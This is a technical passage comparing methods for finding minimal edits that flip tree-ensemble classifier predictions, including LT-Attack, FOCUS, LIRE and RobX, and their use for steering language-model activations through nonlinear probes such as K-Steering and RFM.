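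### Why each step is cheap

At each step, LT-Attack considers only the trees whose leaf boxes have an edge at the current edited point. Each changed coordinate lies on at least one such edge, which keeps it from moving closer to its original value, so a closer tuple has to replace a leaf with such an edge. For each of these trees, LT-Attack intersects the other trees' boxes and keeps the tree's leaves that overlap the intersection. Updating the score for a replacement takes one subtraction and one addition.

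On the ten-digit version of MNIST, each search involved 400 trees, 200 for the original digit and 200 for the new one. On average, about 125 of these trees had an edge at the current point, and the search had about 368 neighbouring tuples to compare. The search took about 159 steps. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each step takes about as much computation as running the ensemble once.

They also tried two other ways to define a neighbour. Moving one coordinate past one edge at a time was slightly faster than LT-Attack on MNIST, but it gave L2 edits about twice as long. Trying every leaf of every tree, even those that conflict with the current tuple, gave edits 25% shorter but took about 23 times as long.

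### Speed and length on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues compared LT-Attack with black-box methods, which run the classifier on chosen inputs without looking at the trees. SignOPT and HSJA use only the predicted label. They start from an input with the desired label, test many points around it to estimate a promising direction, and move along the decision boundary. SignOPT runs the classifier about 200 times per step, and HSJA runs it between 100 and 632 times. Cube changes a few randomly chosen coordinates by the largest amount allowed and keeps the change if it lowers the classifier's margin for the original label.

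These are the results for L-infinity edits on MNIST, using 20 processor threads:

| Method | Average edit, relative to the optimum | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 1 | 375 |
| LT-Attack | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube | 4 | 4.42 |
| HSJA | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

HSJA's time is uncertain. The paper's detailed results list 28.7 seconds for the same test and note that its running time fluctuates.

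Under L2, LT-Attack's edits on MNIST averaged 1.67 times the optimum. Cube's averaged about 7 times, SignOPT's 28 times and HSJA's 34 times, although Cube was not designed for L2. Boundary search probably does badly because a tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat walls parallel to the axes, so the local slope gives little information about where to find a closer wall.

MNIST was one of LT-Attack's harder tests. On datasets with fewer features, its L-infinity edits were usually within 25% of the optimum. On HIGGS, which has 28 features, its edits for a 300-tree model matched the optimum to within rounding and took 0.036 seconds to find, while computing the exact optimum took 52 minutes. On random forests, its L2 edits were at most 7% longer than optimal on all nine datasets, including three with 784 features.

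Zhang and colleagues measured how far the search stops from the optimum by comparing its final leaf tuples with optimal ones, leaving out the random escape moves. On MNIST, a typical pair differed in 33 of the 400 trees. They estimate that a search allowed to change about seven leaves at once could usually have continued to the optimum. But it would be much slower, because the number of combinations to check grows very quickly with the number of leaves changed.

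### How often heuristics fail

Khouna and colleagues compared several other heuristics with exact minimal edits in their 2026 tests of CF-Maps. DiCE samples changes without using the structure of the trees. EECE refines feature tweaking by ranking candidate leaves better and falling back on regions that contain training data, so it always returns a valid edit. LIRE searches only regions that contain training data. The table gives results for random forests of 100 trees of depth 5. Edit lengths are relative to the optimum and include only edits that worked.

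| Dataset | Feature tweaking: failures | Feature tweaking: length | DiCE: failures | DiCE: length | EECE: length | LIRE: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 93.2% | 1.6 | 2.2% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| COMPAS | 41.4% | 1.0 | 15.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| FICO | 63.0% | 1.0 | 16.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Pima diabetes | 79.3% | 3.2 | 1.0% | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Seeds | 78.5% | 1.9 | 1.0% | 4.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

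Feature tweaking fails more often as the ensemble grows, because each tree contributes a smaller share of the total. On the breast cancer data, its failure rate rose from 69% with five trees to 93% with 100. It failed least on COMPAS and FICO, which have only categorical and yes-or-no features. Trees that test a yes-or-no feature all split it in the same way, so one change can affect many of them. The diabetes and Seeds datasets are a better guide for activations because their features are also numerical. Feature tweaking failed on nearly 80% of inputs in those datasets.

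A search method can fail to flip the label or can flip it with a larger edit than necessary, and one breast cancer sample shows both failures. The sample has nine measurements scored from 1 to 10, and the size of an edit is the sum of the changes. Feature tweaking raised adhesion from 1 to 6, an edit of size 5, but this did not flip the forest's label. The smallest possible edit that flips it has size 8. OCEAN found one that changes five measurements, and CF-Maps found one that changes four. EECE's edit had size 9, LIRE's 10 and DiCE's 12.

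Heuristics were also sometimes slower than exact search. Once CF-Maps, an exact method, had built its map, it was faster on every dataset than the heuristics feature tweaking and DiCE. Feature tweaking took 56 to 732 seconds for 1,000 edits, and DiCE took more than 14 minutes. Part of the gap is due to software, since *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* describes a parallel version of feature tweaking that is faster than the public ones. EECE's edits got closer to optimal in larger forests, but with 1,000 trees of depth 10 it needed about 1.5 seconds per edit on the diabetes data.

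These datasets have at most ten features before encoding, which is where CF-Maps works best. The comparison did not include LT-Attack. For a probe on thousands of coordinates, the map would probably be too large to build, and the closest available evidence is LT-Attack's results on 784-pixel images.

### Using the same few coordinates for every edit

Steering may need an edit at every token, but the probe stays the same. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) that edits computed from one ensemble tend to change the same features. They generated 10,000 edits for each of two datasets, MNIST and a web spam dataset with 254 features. In both, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the edits.

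Their method learns this set from a few hundred edits and then searches only within it. It ranks the features by how often they have changed and first allows edits to the top 5%. A statistical test on 100 new inputs checks whether this restriction makes the search miss too many edits that a full search would find. If so, the method expands the set to 10%, 20%, 30% and finally 40% of the features.

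Holding the remaining features at their original values simplifies the trees, because the result of each test on a fixed feature is known and the algorithm can delete the branch not taken. In the toy ensemble, fixing u at 0 turns tree A into a constant −1 and removes tree C's first test, leaving only two thresholds on v. Any edit that flips the pruned ensemble also flips the full one, because no edit to the free features can reach the deleted branches. If the pruned search finds nothing, an edit that changes the fixed features may still exist, so a mixed version then searches the full ensemble.

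Cascioli and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, with both Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program and Veritas. On average, the selected set contained 19.1% of the features, and the pruned search missed 6.4% of the edits a full search would have found. It was 7.7 times as fast as the full search on average, and up to about 36 times. The mixed version had a smaller speedup, particularly on random forests, where it fell back on the full search 22% of the time, compared with 8% for XGBoost.

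For MNIST with XGBoost, the integer program took 20 minutes on 10,000 images, the pruned search 3.2 minutes, and the mixed search 3.6. At those rates, computing the edits for a 200-token reply would take 24 seconds with the integer program and about four seconds with either of the other two. These ensembles had at most 50 trees, so a 250-tree probe would take longer, but in the paper's scaling tests on MNIST, the advantage of pruning grew with the number and depth of the trees.

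At 0.237 seconds per edit, LT-Attack would take about 47 seconds for the same reply. Using one starting point instead of 20 would cut this to a few seconds, but the edits would be longer. The leaf tuple from the previous token's edit might be a good starting point, although Zhang and colleagues did not try anything like this.

The list of frequently changed coordinates may also reflect the probe's sensitivities. Cascioli and colleagues suspect that crossing a few thresholds in some parts of an ensemble changes the output disproportionately. If so, a coordinate can appear in many edits because the probe's output is sensitive to it, even if the network doesn't use it to represent the concept. Restricting every edit to such coordinates could make classifier-specific edits more common.

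### When a longer edit matters

An edit that is longer than necessary overstates the distance to the boundary, and so does restricting which coordinates can change. With u fixed at 0, the shortest L2 edit in the toy ensemble has length 1.8 instead of 1.41. Cascioli and colleagues note that their shortcut overestimates robustness for this reason, even with an exact solver.

The error also differs between ensembles, which can distort comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested LT-Attack on an ordinary MNIST ensemble and on one trained to resist small changes. The average minimal L-infinity edit was 0.014 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.270 for the resistant one, a ratio of about 19. LT-Attack's edits averaged 0.029 and 0.290, a ratio of 10. The same problem could distort a comparison of how large an edit it takes to change the label given by probes on two different layers.

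A verifier's lower bound on the smallest possible edit limits how far a heuristic's edit can be from optimal. For the ordinary MNIST ensemble, a verifier gave an average lower bound of 0.011 in about nine seconds, so LT-Attack's average of 0.029 was at most about 2.6 times the optimum. Under L2, the bound was much looser: the verifier's lower bound was 0.013, while LT-Attack's average was 0.072.

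For interpretation, which coordinates an edit changes may matter more than its length. In the toy ensemble, feature tweaking changes only v, while the L2 optimum changes u and v equally, so the two edits suggest different accounts of what the probe relies on. Even exact edits can differ in this way, as those from OCEAN and CF-Maps did on the breast cancer sample.

Steering depends less on having the shortest edit. A minimal edit stops just past the probe's decision boundary, and the network's behaviour may not change at the same point. Users of linear steering vectors already try a range of strengths for this reason. A somewhat longer edit may work better if it goes further into the region with the desired label, as the edit to (1, 1.8) does in the toy ensemble. The extra length is harmful if it changes coordinates unrelated to the concept, or if it pushes the activation so far that the model's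 text becomes incoherent. An edit 1.67 times the minimal length may or may not be harmful, and the only way to find out is to run the model with the edit applied.

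## Smooth approximations and gradient-based alternatives

A tree ensemble's score is flat between thresholds, so its gradient is zero there and doesn't show which way to move the activation. Turning each jump into a slope gives the score a usable gradient, and we can then use the methods that work for differentiable classifiers. We can either smooth the trained trees or train a differentiable classifier to replace them.

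### Replacing each test with a sigmoid

Lucic, Haned and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, keep the structure, thresholds and leaf scores of the trained trees and soften only the tests. A test such as "is u above 1?" normally gives 0 or 1. FOCUS replaces it with a sigmoid,

s(σ(u − 1)), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the threshold. The number σ sets the steepness, and larger values bring the curve closer to the original jump. An activation now reaches every leaf to some degree, which is the product of the sigmoids along the path. The tree outputs the sum of its leaf scores, each multiplied by that degree.

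For the toy ensemble, let

a = s(σ(u − 1)), b = s(σ(v − 1.8)), c = s(σ(u − 3)), d = s(σ(v − 1)).

Trees A and B become 2a − 1 and 2b − 1. Tree C gives −1 only when u is at most 3 and v is at most 1, so it becomes 1 − 2(1 − c)(1 − d). The smoothed score is their sum:

F̃(u, v) = 2a + 2b − 1 − 2(1 − c)(1 − d).

The slope of each sigmoid is σ times its value times one minus its value, which gives the gradient:

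∂F̃/∂u = 2σ[a(1 − a) + c(1 − c)(1 − d)]

∂F̃/∂v = 2σ[b(1 − b) + d(1 − d)(1 − c)]

The table compares the smoothed trees at two steepnesses with the original trees, starting from the point (0, 0). "Nearest boundary point" is the point closest to the start in L2 distance where the score reaches zero or, for the original trees, jumps past it.

| Version | Score at (0, 0) | Gradient at (0, 0) | Nearest boundary point | Trees' label just past that point |
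|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness 1 | −1.57 | (0.46, 0.62) | (0.87, 1.38) | negative |
| Steepness 10 | −2.9998 | (0.0009, 0.0009) | (1.11, 1.11) | positive |
| Original trees | −3 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | positive |

At steepness 1 the gradient is large, but the smoothed boundary is in the wrong place. The shortest edit that crosses it has length 1.63, more than the true minimum of 1.41, and doesn't flip the trees, because A and B both still output −1. At steepness 10 the shortest edit flips the trees and is only 11% too long, but the gradient at the start is about 600 times smaller than at steepness 1. At steepness 100 each component of the gradient is around 10⁻⁴¹, which is effectively zero.

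### How FOCUS searches

FOCUS reduces this conflict by using the smoothed trees for the direction and the original trees for the verdict. With two labels, the smoothed probability of the original negative label is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ·(−F̃))), where τ controls how sharply the probability responds to the score. FOCUS minimises

[1 if the original trees still give the old label, otherwise 0] × p + β × d(x, x′).

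The search continues past a point such as (0.87, 1.38) because the trees still classify it as negative, so the first term still applies. Once the prediction flips, that term vanishes and the distance term moves the point back towards the start. Lucic and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments, where the average distance grew until the prediction had flipped for every input and then began to fall.

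The weight β has to be chosen to match the steepness. With τ = 1 and L2 distance, moving away from (0, 0) lowers the total only if β is below about 0.11 at steepness 1, or 0.00006 at steepness 10. FOCUS uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, so a small gradient can still produce useful movement if the distance term doesn't outweigh it.

A single value of σ may not suit activations, because their coordinates can have very different spreads. A sigmoid that is gradual for one coordinate may be almost a step function for another. Lucic and colleagues could use one σ for every feature because they rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. Standardising the activations before fitting the trees would help, as long as we convert the edit back to the original units.

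### How close FOCUS gets

Lucic and colleagues tested FOCUS on single trees, random forests and boosted trees, using four tabular datasets with 6 to 23 features. They computed edits under L1, L2 and cosine distance (which depends only on the angle between the original and edited inputs), giving 36 combinations of dataset, model and distance. FOCUS changed the predicted class of every test input in all 36, while feature tweaking failed to do so for some inputs on two of the boosted ensembles. FOCUS's average edit was significantly shorter than feature tweaking's in 20 combinations, longer in eight, and not significantly different in the other eight.

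The perfect success rate is partly due to tuning. For each combination, σ, τ, β and the step size were chosen to give the shortest average edit among settings that flipped every input. The resulting smoothed models agreed with the original trees on 70% to 95% of inputs. A smoothed model can therefore disagree with the trees on 30% of inputs and still lead to valid edits, provided the original trees decide when the label has flipped.

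The same results show that FOCUS's edits were longer than necessary in some cases. On single trees under L2, its average edit was 11% to 19% longer than feature tweaking's on three of the four datasets. On the random forest for wine quality under L1, it was 40% longer. FOCUS's average edit exceeded the minimal average by at least these percentages, because no edit that flips the label can be shorter than the minimal one.

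In their comparison of exact solvers, Khouna and colleagues name FOCUS among heuristics that regularly return edits far from optimal, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. They cite two earlier studies, but one of these, the CF-Maps experiments by Khouna and colleagues, tested four other heuristics and not FOCUS, so it is only indirect evidence about FOCUS.

In the toy ensemble, for example, the gradient at (0, 0) points along the diagonal at steepness 10, so under L1 the search can get stuck near (1, 1), as LT-Attack does. Starting from several points would help here too.

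### Training a substitute

The other approach is to leave the trees unchanged and train a differentiable classifier, such as a small neural network, as a substitute. This classifier can be trained on the same concept labels as the trees or on the trees' scores. Training on the scores is called distillation.

A practical advantage of distillation is that the trees can score any activation, so we can run the language model on unlabelled text and collect as many training examples as we like, including extra ones near the trees' boundary. A network trained on the original labels is a second probe for the same concept and won't necessarily reproduce the trees' mistakes.

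Either way, the edit follows the substitute's boundary, and we have to run the trees on the result to see whether they flip. In the earlier two-strip staircase, the concept is present when u + v exceeds 1, but the tree requires v above 0.75 in the left half of the square and above 0.25 in the right half. Suppose the substitute has learned the true diagonal, and the activation is (0.1, 0.3):

| Edit computed from | End point | Length | Tree's label | u + v |
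|---|---|---|---|---|
| the substitute | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.42 | negative | 1 |
| the tree | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.4 | positive | 0.8 |

The substitute's edit reaches the concept's boundary but fails the check, while the tree's edit passes the check but stops short of the concept. The substitute's edit is therefore wrong as an explanation of the tree, but better for steering. We can't tell from a failed check which classifier is at fault.

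When we need the trees' prediction to flip, we can lengthen the edit computed from the substitute until it does. LT-Attack can then start from this longer edit and shorten it using only the trees.

A smooth substitute makes gradient descent possible, but it doesn't make the minimal edit easy to find. Artelt and colleagues prove that good approximations are also hard to guarantee for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs. The probe in the next method is a ReLU network.

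### K-Steering

Steering with a differentiable probe can skip the trees altogether. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train one neural network to recognise several attributes at once from the last token's activation. It has two hidden layers of 256 units and one output, or logit, per attribute. Their method, K-Steering, changes an activation x by

x′ = x − α∇L(x),

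where L is the average logit of the attributes to avoid minus the average logit of those to encourage, and α is the strength. It can take one step or several, with α shrinking each time. It doesn't look for the smallest edit. For each combination of attributes, a search sets α to the largest value at which GPT-4o-mini still judges the text coherent.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a single K-Steering step towards three attributes averages three directions, much as linear steering does. Unlike linear steering, K-Steering recomputes those directions at each activation.

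Oozeer and colleagues built two sets of tasks, ToneBank, with six conversational tones, and DebateMix, with ten styles of argument. They compared K-Steering with difference-of-means vectors on OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, editing one layer in one step. To measure the effect, they trained another classifier of the same design on the model's final layer and recorded how much the probability of the intended attributes rose:

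| Task and model | One attribute: difference of means | One attribute: K-Steering | Three attributes: difference of means | Three attributes: K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| ToneBank, Llama | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| ToneBank, Mistral | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| DebateMix, OLMo | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| DebateMix, Llama | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

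With two attributes K-Steering was ahead in four of the five cases, but on Mistral the difference-of-means vectors did better, by 0.12 to 0.09.

These figures describe activations, and the evidence from the generated text is weaker. For each model, task and number of attributes, a language model judged the text generated for the combination where the classifier's scores for the two methods differed most. The judge favored the same method as the classifier in 10 of 15 cases, sometimes by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one debate style on Llama, the judge gave K-Steering 0.37 and difference of means 0.38, although the classifier's averages for single styles were 0.56 and 0.02. An edit that follows one classifier's gradient may change a similar classifier's output much more than it changes the text.

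The advantage also disappeared when edits were applied to every layer. On six pairs of debate styles, each with one to encourage and one to avoid, K-Steering scored higher on two, lower on two and the same on two. Taking several smaller steps gave similar scores over a narrower range of strengths, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of steps.

K-Steering seemed to do little damage to the models' other abilities. On a small sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models steered for tone with K-Steering were exactly as accurate as unsteered ones, while difference-of-means steering lowered Llama's accuracy from 57.3% to as low as 52.8%.

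### One steering vector from a nonlinear probe

Gao and colleagues' objection to nonlinear probes was that they don't naturally yield one reusable vector. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, get one by averaging over gradients. They use Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs), which predict a concept by comparing a new activation with the training activations. The similarity of two activations x and z is

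K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / ℓ),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. M starts as the identity, which treats all directions alike. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Fit a predictor f, a weighted sum of similarities to the n training activations.
2. Replace M with the average gradient outer product, M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

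For any unit vector w, wᵀMw is the average of (w·∇f)² over the training activations. The top eigenvector of M maximizes this average, so it is the direction in which small changes affect the prediction most. For a linear probe, every gradient is the weight vector, so the top eigenvector is that vector scaled to length 1. An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so Beaglehole and colleagues choose the sign that makes it correlate positively with the labels. They then add a multiple of the vector to every token's activation, using a separate vector for each layer.

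They compared RFM with linear regression, logistic regression, difference of means and PCA on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. PCA here takes the main direction of the differences between paired examples. When they steered the models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, GPT-4o rated RFM highest overall, and PCA produced no valid translations. They ran 15 of the programs that got the top rating, and 14 worked. The other needed one stray bracket removed. All five methods did about equally well on translation into Mandarin, German and Spanish.

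RFM can also learn from graded labels. Trained on product reviews rated from 1 to 5, it produced a vector that smoothly shifted the reviews the models wrote between negative and positive as the vector's strength changed.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, including moods, fears, favourite places and fields of expertise. They trained each vector on prompts with and without an opening instruction to adopt the concept. They then asked the steered model five questions per concept at several steering strengths. GPT-4o judged whether the answers fitted the concept, and the best answer across strengths counted for each question.

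| Method | Same token at every layer | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Difference of means | 42.1% | 74.4% |
| PCA | 40.9% | 73.8% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% |

For each layer, the right-hand column uses activations from whichever of four tokens at the end of the prompt draws most on the opening instruction. Choosing the token this way added 29 points to the score of RFM, the nonlinear probe, and 32 to that of difference of means, so RFM's lead fell from 7 points to 4.

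Davarmanesh and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no training labels with graded labels measuring how much the token attended to the instruction. RFM rose to 94.8% and linear regression to 83.5%. Boosted regression trees can also fit graded labels, so anyone training a tree probe for steering could use both improvements. These results suggest that the improvements would probably matter more than the choice of probe.

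Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that directions learned by classification can steer a model. A direction that separates English from Chinese text need not steer a model from one language to the other, and they illustrate a simple case in which the separating and steering directions are quite different.

### The gradient outer product of a tree ensemble

We can't use the same method on an ordinary tree ensemble. Its gradient is zero at every activation that isn't exactly on a threshold, so the average gradient outer product is the zero matrix. Every direction is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, and none has a larger eigenvalue than the others.

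Finite differences can fill the gap. For each coordinate, we move the activation up and down by h, and divide the difference between the two scores by 2h. These are the results for the toy ensemble at (0, 0):

| Step h | Estimated slope in u | Estimated slope in v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The step has to be long enough to cross a threshold, and the direction depends on which thresholds it crosses. At h = 2, v looks twice as important as u, because raising v by 2 flips two trees and raising u by 2 flips one. At h = 4 they look equal again. Scaling each coordinate's step to its spread would make more sense for activations. The computation is modest, since coordinates that no tree splits on have a slope of zero, and Kantchelian and colleagues' symbolic prediction finds the effects of all single-coordinate changes in one pass through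 the trees.

FOCUS's sigmoids would also supply gradients, but steep ones let a few activations dominate the average. At steepness 10, the slope in u is 0.0009 at (0, 0) and 5 at (1, 0), which is on a threshold. The outer product squares these slopes, so the activation at the threshold gets about 30 million times the weight of the other. A gentler sigmoid spreads the weight more evenly but approximates the trees less closely. There appear to be no published tests of steering vectors computed from a tree ensemble in either way.

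A single vector may also discard the very thing that made the trees worth fitting. Take the earlier concept that is present when exactly one of two coordinates is high, with 1 as high and 0 as low. The smooth function u + v − 2uv gives the right answer at all four corners, with these gradients:

| Activation | Concept | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | absent | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | present | (1, −1) |
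| (0, 1) | present | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | absent | (−1, −1) |

The average gradient is zero, and the average outer product is the identity matrix, so all directions rank equally. No fixed vector can add this concept, because u has to go up when both coordinates are 0 and down when both are 1. An edit computed separately for each activation can raise or lower u as needed. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* describes plans to adapt RFM steering to specific inputs.

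### What the trees still contribute

K-Steering already computes a new direction for each activation, so trees aren't needed for that. Accuracy isn't much of a reason to prefer them either, given how well logistic regression did against XGBoost on raw activations. If the only aim is to steer, it makes more sense to start with a difference-of-means vector or a differentiable probe.

The case for using trees is stronger when we want to change only a few interpretable coordinates, such as neurons or autoencoder features, because a gradient step usually changes all of them. Exact solvers for trees can also prove that an edit is minimal, which gradient descent can't do, although exact methods also exist for small neural networks.

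A tree ensemble can also help choose the strength of an edit whose direction comes from a linear vector, as in SteerBoost.

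## Keeping the edit close to real data

A minimal edit ends just past a threshold, at the edge of a region where the ensemble gives the new label. That region often contains no training example. An ensemble can have millions of regions of constant score, but N training activations can occupy at most N of them. In *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the regions of random forests and found that a handful of trees could produce more than a million. Most occupied regions held a single example. A probe trained on 1,024 activations probably leaves nearly all of its regions empty.

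The trees still assign a label in a region with no training data by adding up leaf scores learned from examples elsewhere. Parmentier and Vidal observe that random forests' predictions tend to be arbitrary where data is sparse, and that an unconstrained search will return a point in such a region if one is nearby. For this reason, *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) argues that a counterfactual explanation should be connected to the classifier's training data.

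Suppose the toy ensemble's training data has four activations with the concept, at (2, 2.4), (2.5, 3), (3.5, 2.2) and (4, 3). From (0, 0), the minimal L2 edit ends just past (1, 1), where trees A and C outvote tree B. All four examples have v above 1.8, so all three trees vote positive for them. The edit therefore ends in a combination of leaves that no training example with the concept reaches.

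### An isolation forest as a constraint

An isolation forest detects outliers with trees that ignore labels. Each tree repeatedly splits a random sample of the data, at a random threshold on a random coordinate, until the examples are separated. An unusual example tends to be alone after a few splits, so a short path suggests an outlier. Parmentier and Vidal appear to have been the first to add this test to a search for minimal edits. They fit the isolation forest only to training examples of the target class, so an edit passes if the edited example looks typical of that class.

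Khouna and colleagues use a slightly refined version in their comparison of exact solvers. A leaf at depth D that holds m training examples gets the corrected path length

L = D + c(m),

where c(m) estimates how many more splits it would take to separate those examples. It is 0 for one example, 1 for two, and 2 ln(m − 1) + 1.154 − 2(m − 1)/m for more. If H(x) is the average of L over the leaves that x reaches, and each tree was grown from M examples, the outlier score is

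s(x) = 2^(−H(x)/c(M)).

An activation with an average path length scores about 0.5, and an obvious outlier scores closer to 1.

Setting a maximum score s* is equivalent to setting a minimum path length, H(x) ≥ −c(M) log₂ s*, which avoids an exponential that would be awkward for a solver. With samples of 256 activations, c(M) is about 10.24, so a maximum score of 0.6 requires an average path length of at least 7.55. H(x) is a sum of leaf variables multiplied by fixed numbers, the same form as the constraint on the label. The isolation trees can therefore be encoded like the probe's trees, with one more inequality. Their thresholds add to the probe's, which makes the program larger.

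Khouna and colleagues tested this on soft-voting forests, using 100 isolation trees and a cut-off that flags 10% of the training examples as outliers. These are CPCF's results on five of the ten datasets, where "plausible" means that the edit passes the outlier test:

| Dataset | Plausible without the constraint | Median seconds without it | Median seconds with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 18% | 1.6 | 18.5 |
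| Breast cancer | 22% | 1.9 | 16.5 |
| Spambase | 50% | 11.6 | 43.4 |
| Online News | 82% | 6.3 | 21.6 |
| Adult | 96% | 4.6 | 10.9 |

With the constraint, every edit was plausible on all ten datasets, but the median time on each rose by a factor of 2.4 to 11. At the speed measured on Spambase, computing the edits for a 200-token reply would take almost two and a half hours.

The 100% pass rate does not prove that the edits are realistic, because the constraint allows the solver to return only edits that pass. An isolation tree places its thresholds within the range of its training data, so an activation far outside that range ends up in the same outer leaves as the most extreme real examples and gets the same path length.

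The isolation forest test may also be too easy to pass in thousands of dimensions. With samples of 256, a path through a tree has about ten comparisons, so 100 trees make about 1,000 comparisons on an activation. If these are spread at random over Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 coordinates, there is less than one comparison for every three coordinates. On average, only one or two would involve the coordinates changed by a five-coordinate edit, however large the changes. If the original activation passes, the edited one will nearly always pass too. Fitting the forest only to the coordinates that the edit may change would make the test stricter.

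The distance added by requiring plausible edits varies just as much as the plausibility rate. In Parmentier and Vidal's original experiment, none of the unconstrained minimal edits on the credit card data were plausible, and adding the constraint raised the average distance from 0.03 to 0.56. On Spambase, all the edits were already plausible and the average distance stayed at 0.02. Khouna and colleagues later found that 70% of unconstrained edits were plausible on the credit card data and 50% on Spambase. They had corrected the path lengths, computed edits towards either class instead of only one, and dropped some restrictions on which features could change. A plausibility rate therefore depends on the details of the test as well as on the edits.

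Other density models can also keep the edit close to real data. *CountARFactuals* (Dandl, Blesch et al., 2024) uses adversarial random forests, which are generative models built from trees, either to measure plausibility or to produce the edits directly. CF-Maps can discard implausible boxes while building its map, so later queries don't search them.

### Boxes that contain training data

LIRE, short for "live region search", considers only the regions that real data points occupy. To prepare, it runs every training example through the ensemble, records the leaf the example reaches in each tree, and intersects the boxes of those leaves. For a new activation, LIRE computes the distance to every occupied box with the desired label and returns the nearest point in the closest box. It always finds an edit if the ensemble gives that label to at least one training example.

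In the toy ensemble, the closest occupied positive box has u between 1 and 3 and v above 1.8. LIRE's edit goes to the box's corner at (1, 1.8), a distance of 2.06. The distance is 1.41 for the minimal edit and 3.12 for the nearest training example with the concept.

The dataset with the most features in Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's tests was Swarm, whose 2,400 numerical features come fairly close to the size of an activation. On a single processor core, LIRE took 0.8 seconds per edit for a forest of 100 trees and 1.3 seconds for 1,000 trees. Feature tweaking and OCEAN both exceeded the 500-second limit. With 1,000 trees, the nearest real example with the desired label was about five times as far from the original input as LIRE's edit under L2, and 19 times as far under L1.

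A typical probe would be easier because it has fewer training examples. Searching a million boxes in 100 dimensions reportedly takes less than a second on a laptop. At that rate, searching 1,024 boxes in 3,584 dimensions would take less than 0.04 seconds, or about seven seconds for a 200-token reply with one search per token.

But LIRE's edits can be much longer than the minimum. Where OCEAN finished, LIRE's edits were about 2 to 11 times as long as OCEAN's optimal ones, with the largest gap on Spambase under L2. Those forests had fully grown trees with up to hundreds of leaves each. With the depth-5 trees in Khouna and colleagues' tests of CF-Maps, LIRE's edits averaged at most 3.4 times the optimal length. The gap tends to widen in larger ensembles, because the number of regions keeps growing while the number of occupied regions can't exceed the number of examples.

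Some of the extra length comes from avoiding empty regions, but an activation in an occupied box can still be far from the data. LIRE in effect treats the data as equally dense throughout each occupied box and absent elsewhere. When a probe has about two thresholds per coordinate, many boxes are unbounded in many directions. The edit moves the activation to the nearest part of the box, which may be far from the example inside it. Even in the toy ensemble, the edited activation at (1, 1.8) is 1.17 from the nearest example, more than half the length of the edit.

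Unlabelled text could help shorten the edits. Running the language model on more text produces more activations, the ensemble labels them, and each one may add an occupied box. With more boxes to choose from, the edits can only get shorter or stay the same length.

### Edits that survive retraining

A label that comes from an accident of training may change when we retrain the ensemble. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) trained XGBoost on data about German loan applicants, computed edits, then removed one training example and retrained. About 27% of the edits from feature tweaking and FOCUS no longer flipped the label.

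The RobX method takes an edit from any other algorithm and checks whether it is stable enough. It adds random noise to the edited input 1,000 times and runs the ensemble on each result. The edit's stability is the average predicted probability of the new label minus the standard deviation of those probabilities. An edit that stops just past a threshold has neighbours on both sides, which lowers the average and raises the deviation. If the stability is too low, RobX moves the edit step by step towards nearby stable training examples until it passes the check.

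A simpler remedy is to require a higher predicted probability from the ensemble. Dutta and colleagues tried this with FOCUS on HELOC, a home-equity loan dataset. They computed edits on a model trained on half of the data, then checked them on models trained on the other half. The last column gives the share of edits flagged by the local outlier factor, a test that compares the density of the training data around a point with the density around its neighbours.

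| Probability required | Average L1 length | Still valid after retraining | Flagged as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 29.5% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 92.2% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 98.9% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 2.11 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.5, followed by RobX | 1.52 | 100% | 5% |

A margin alone made the edits more robust but less realistic, probably because the search follows the ensemble's score into regions with little data. RobX reached the same robustness with shorter, far more realistic edits, though they were still about seven times as long as the original edits.

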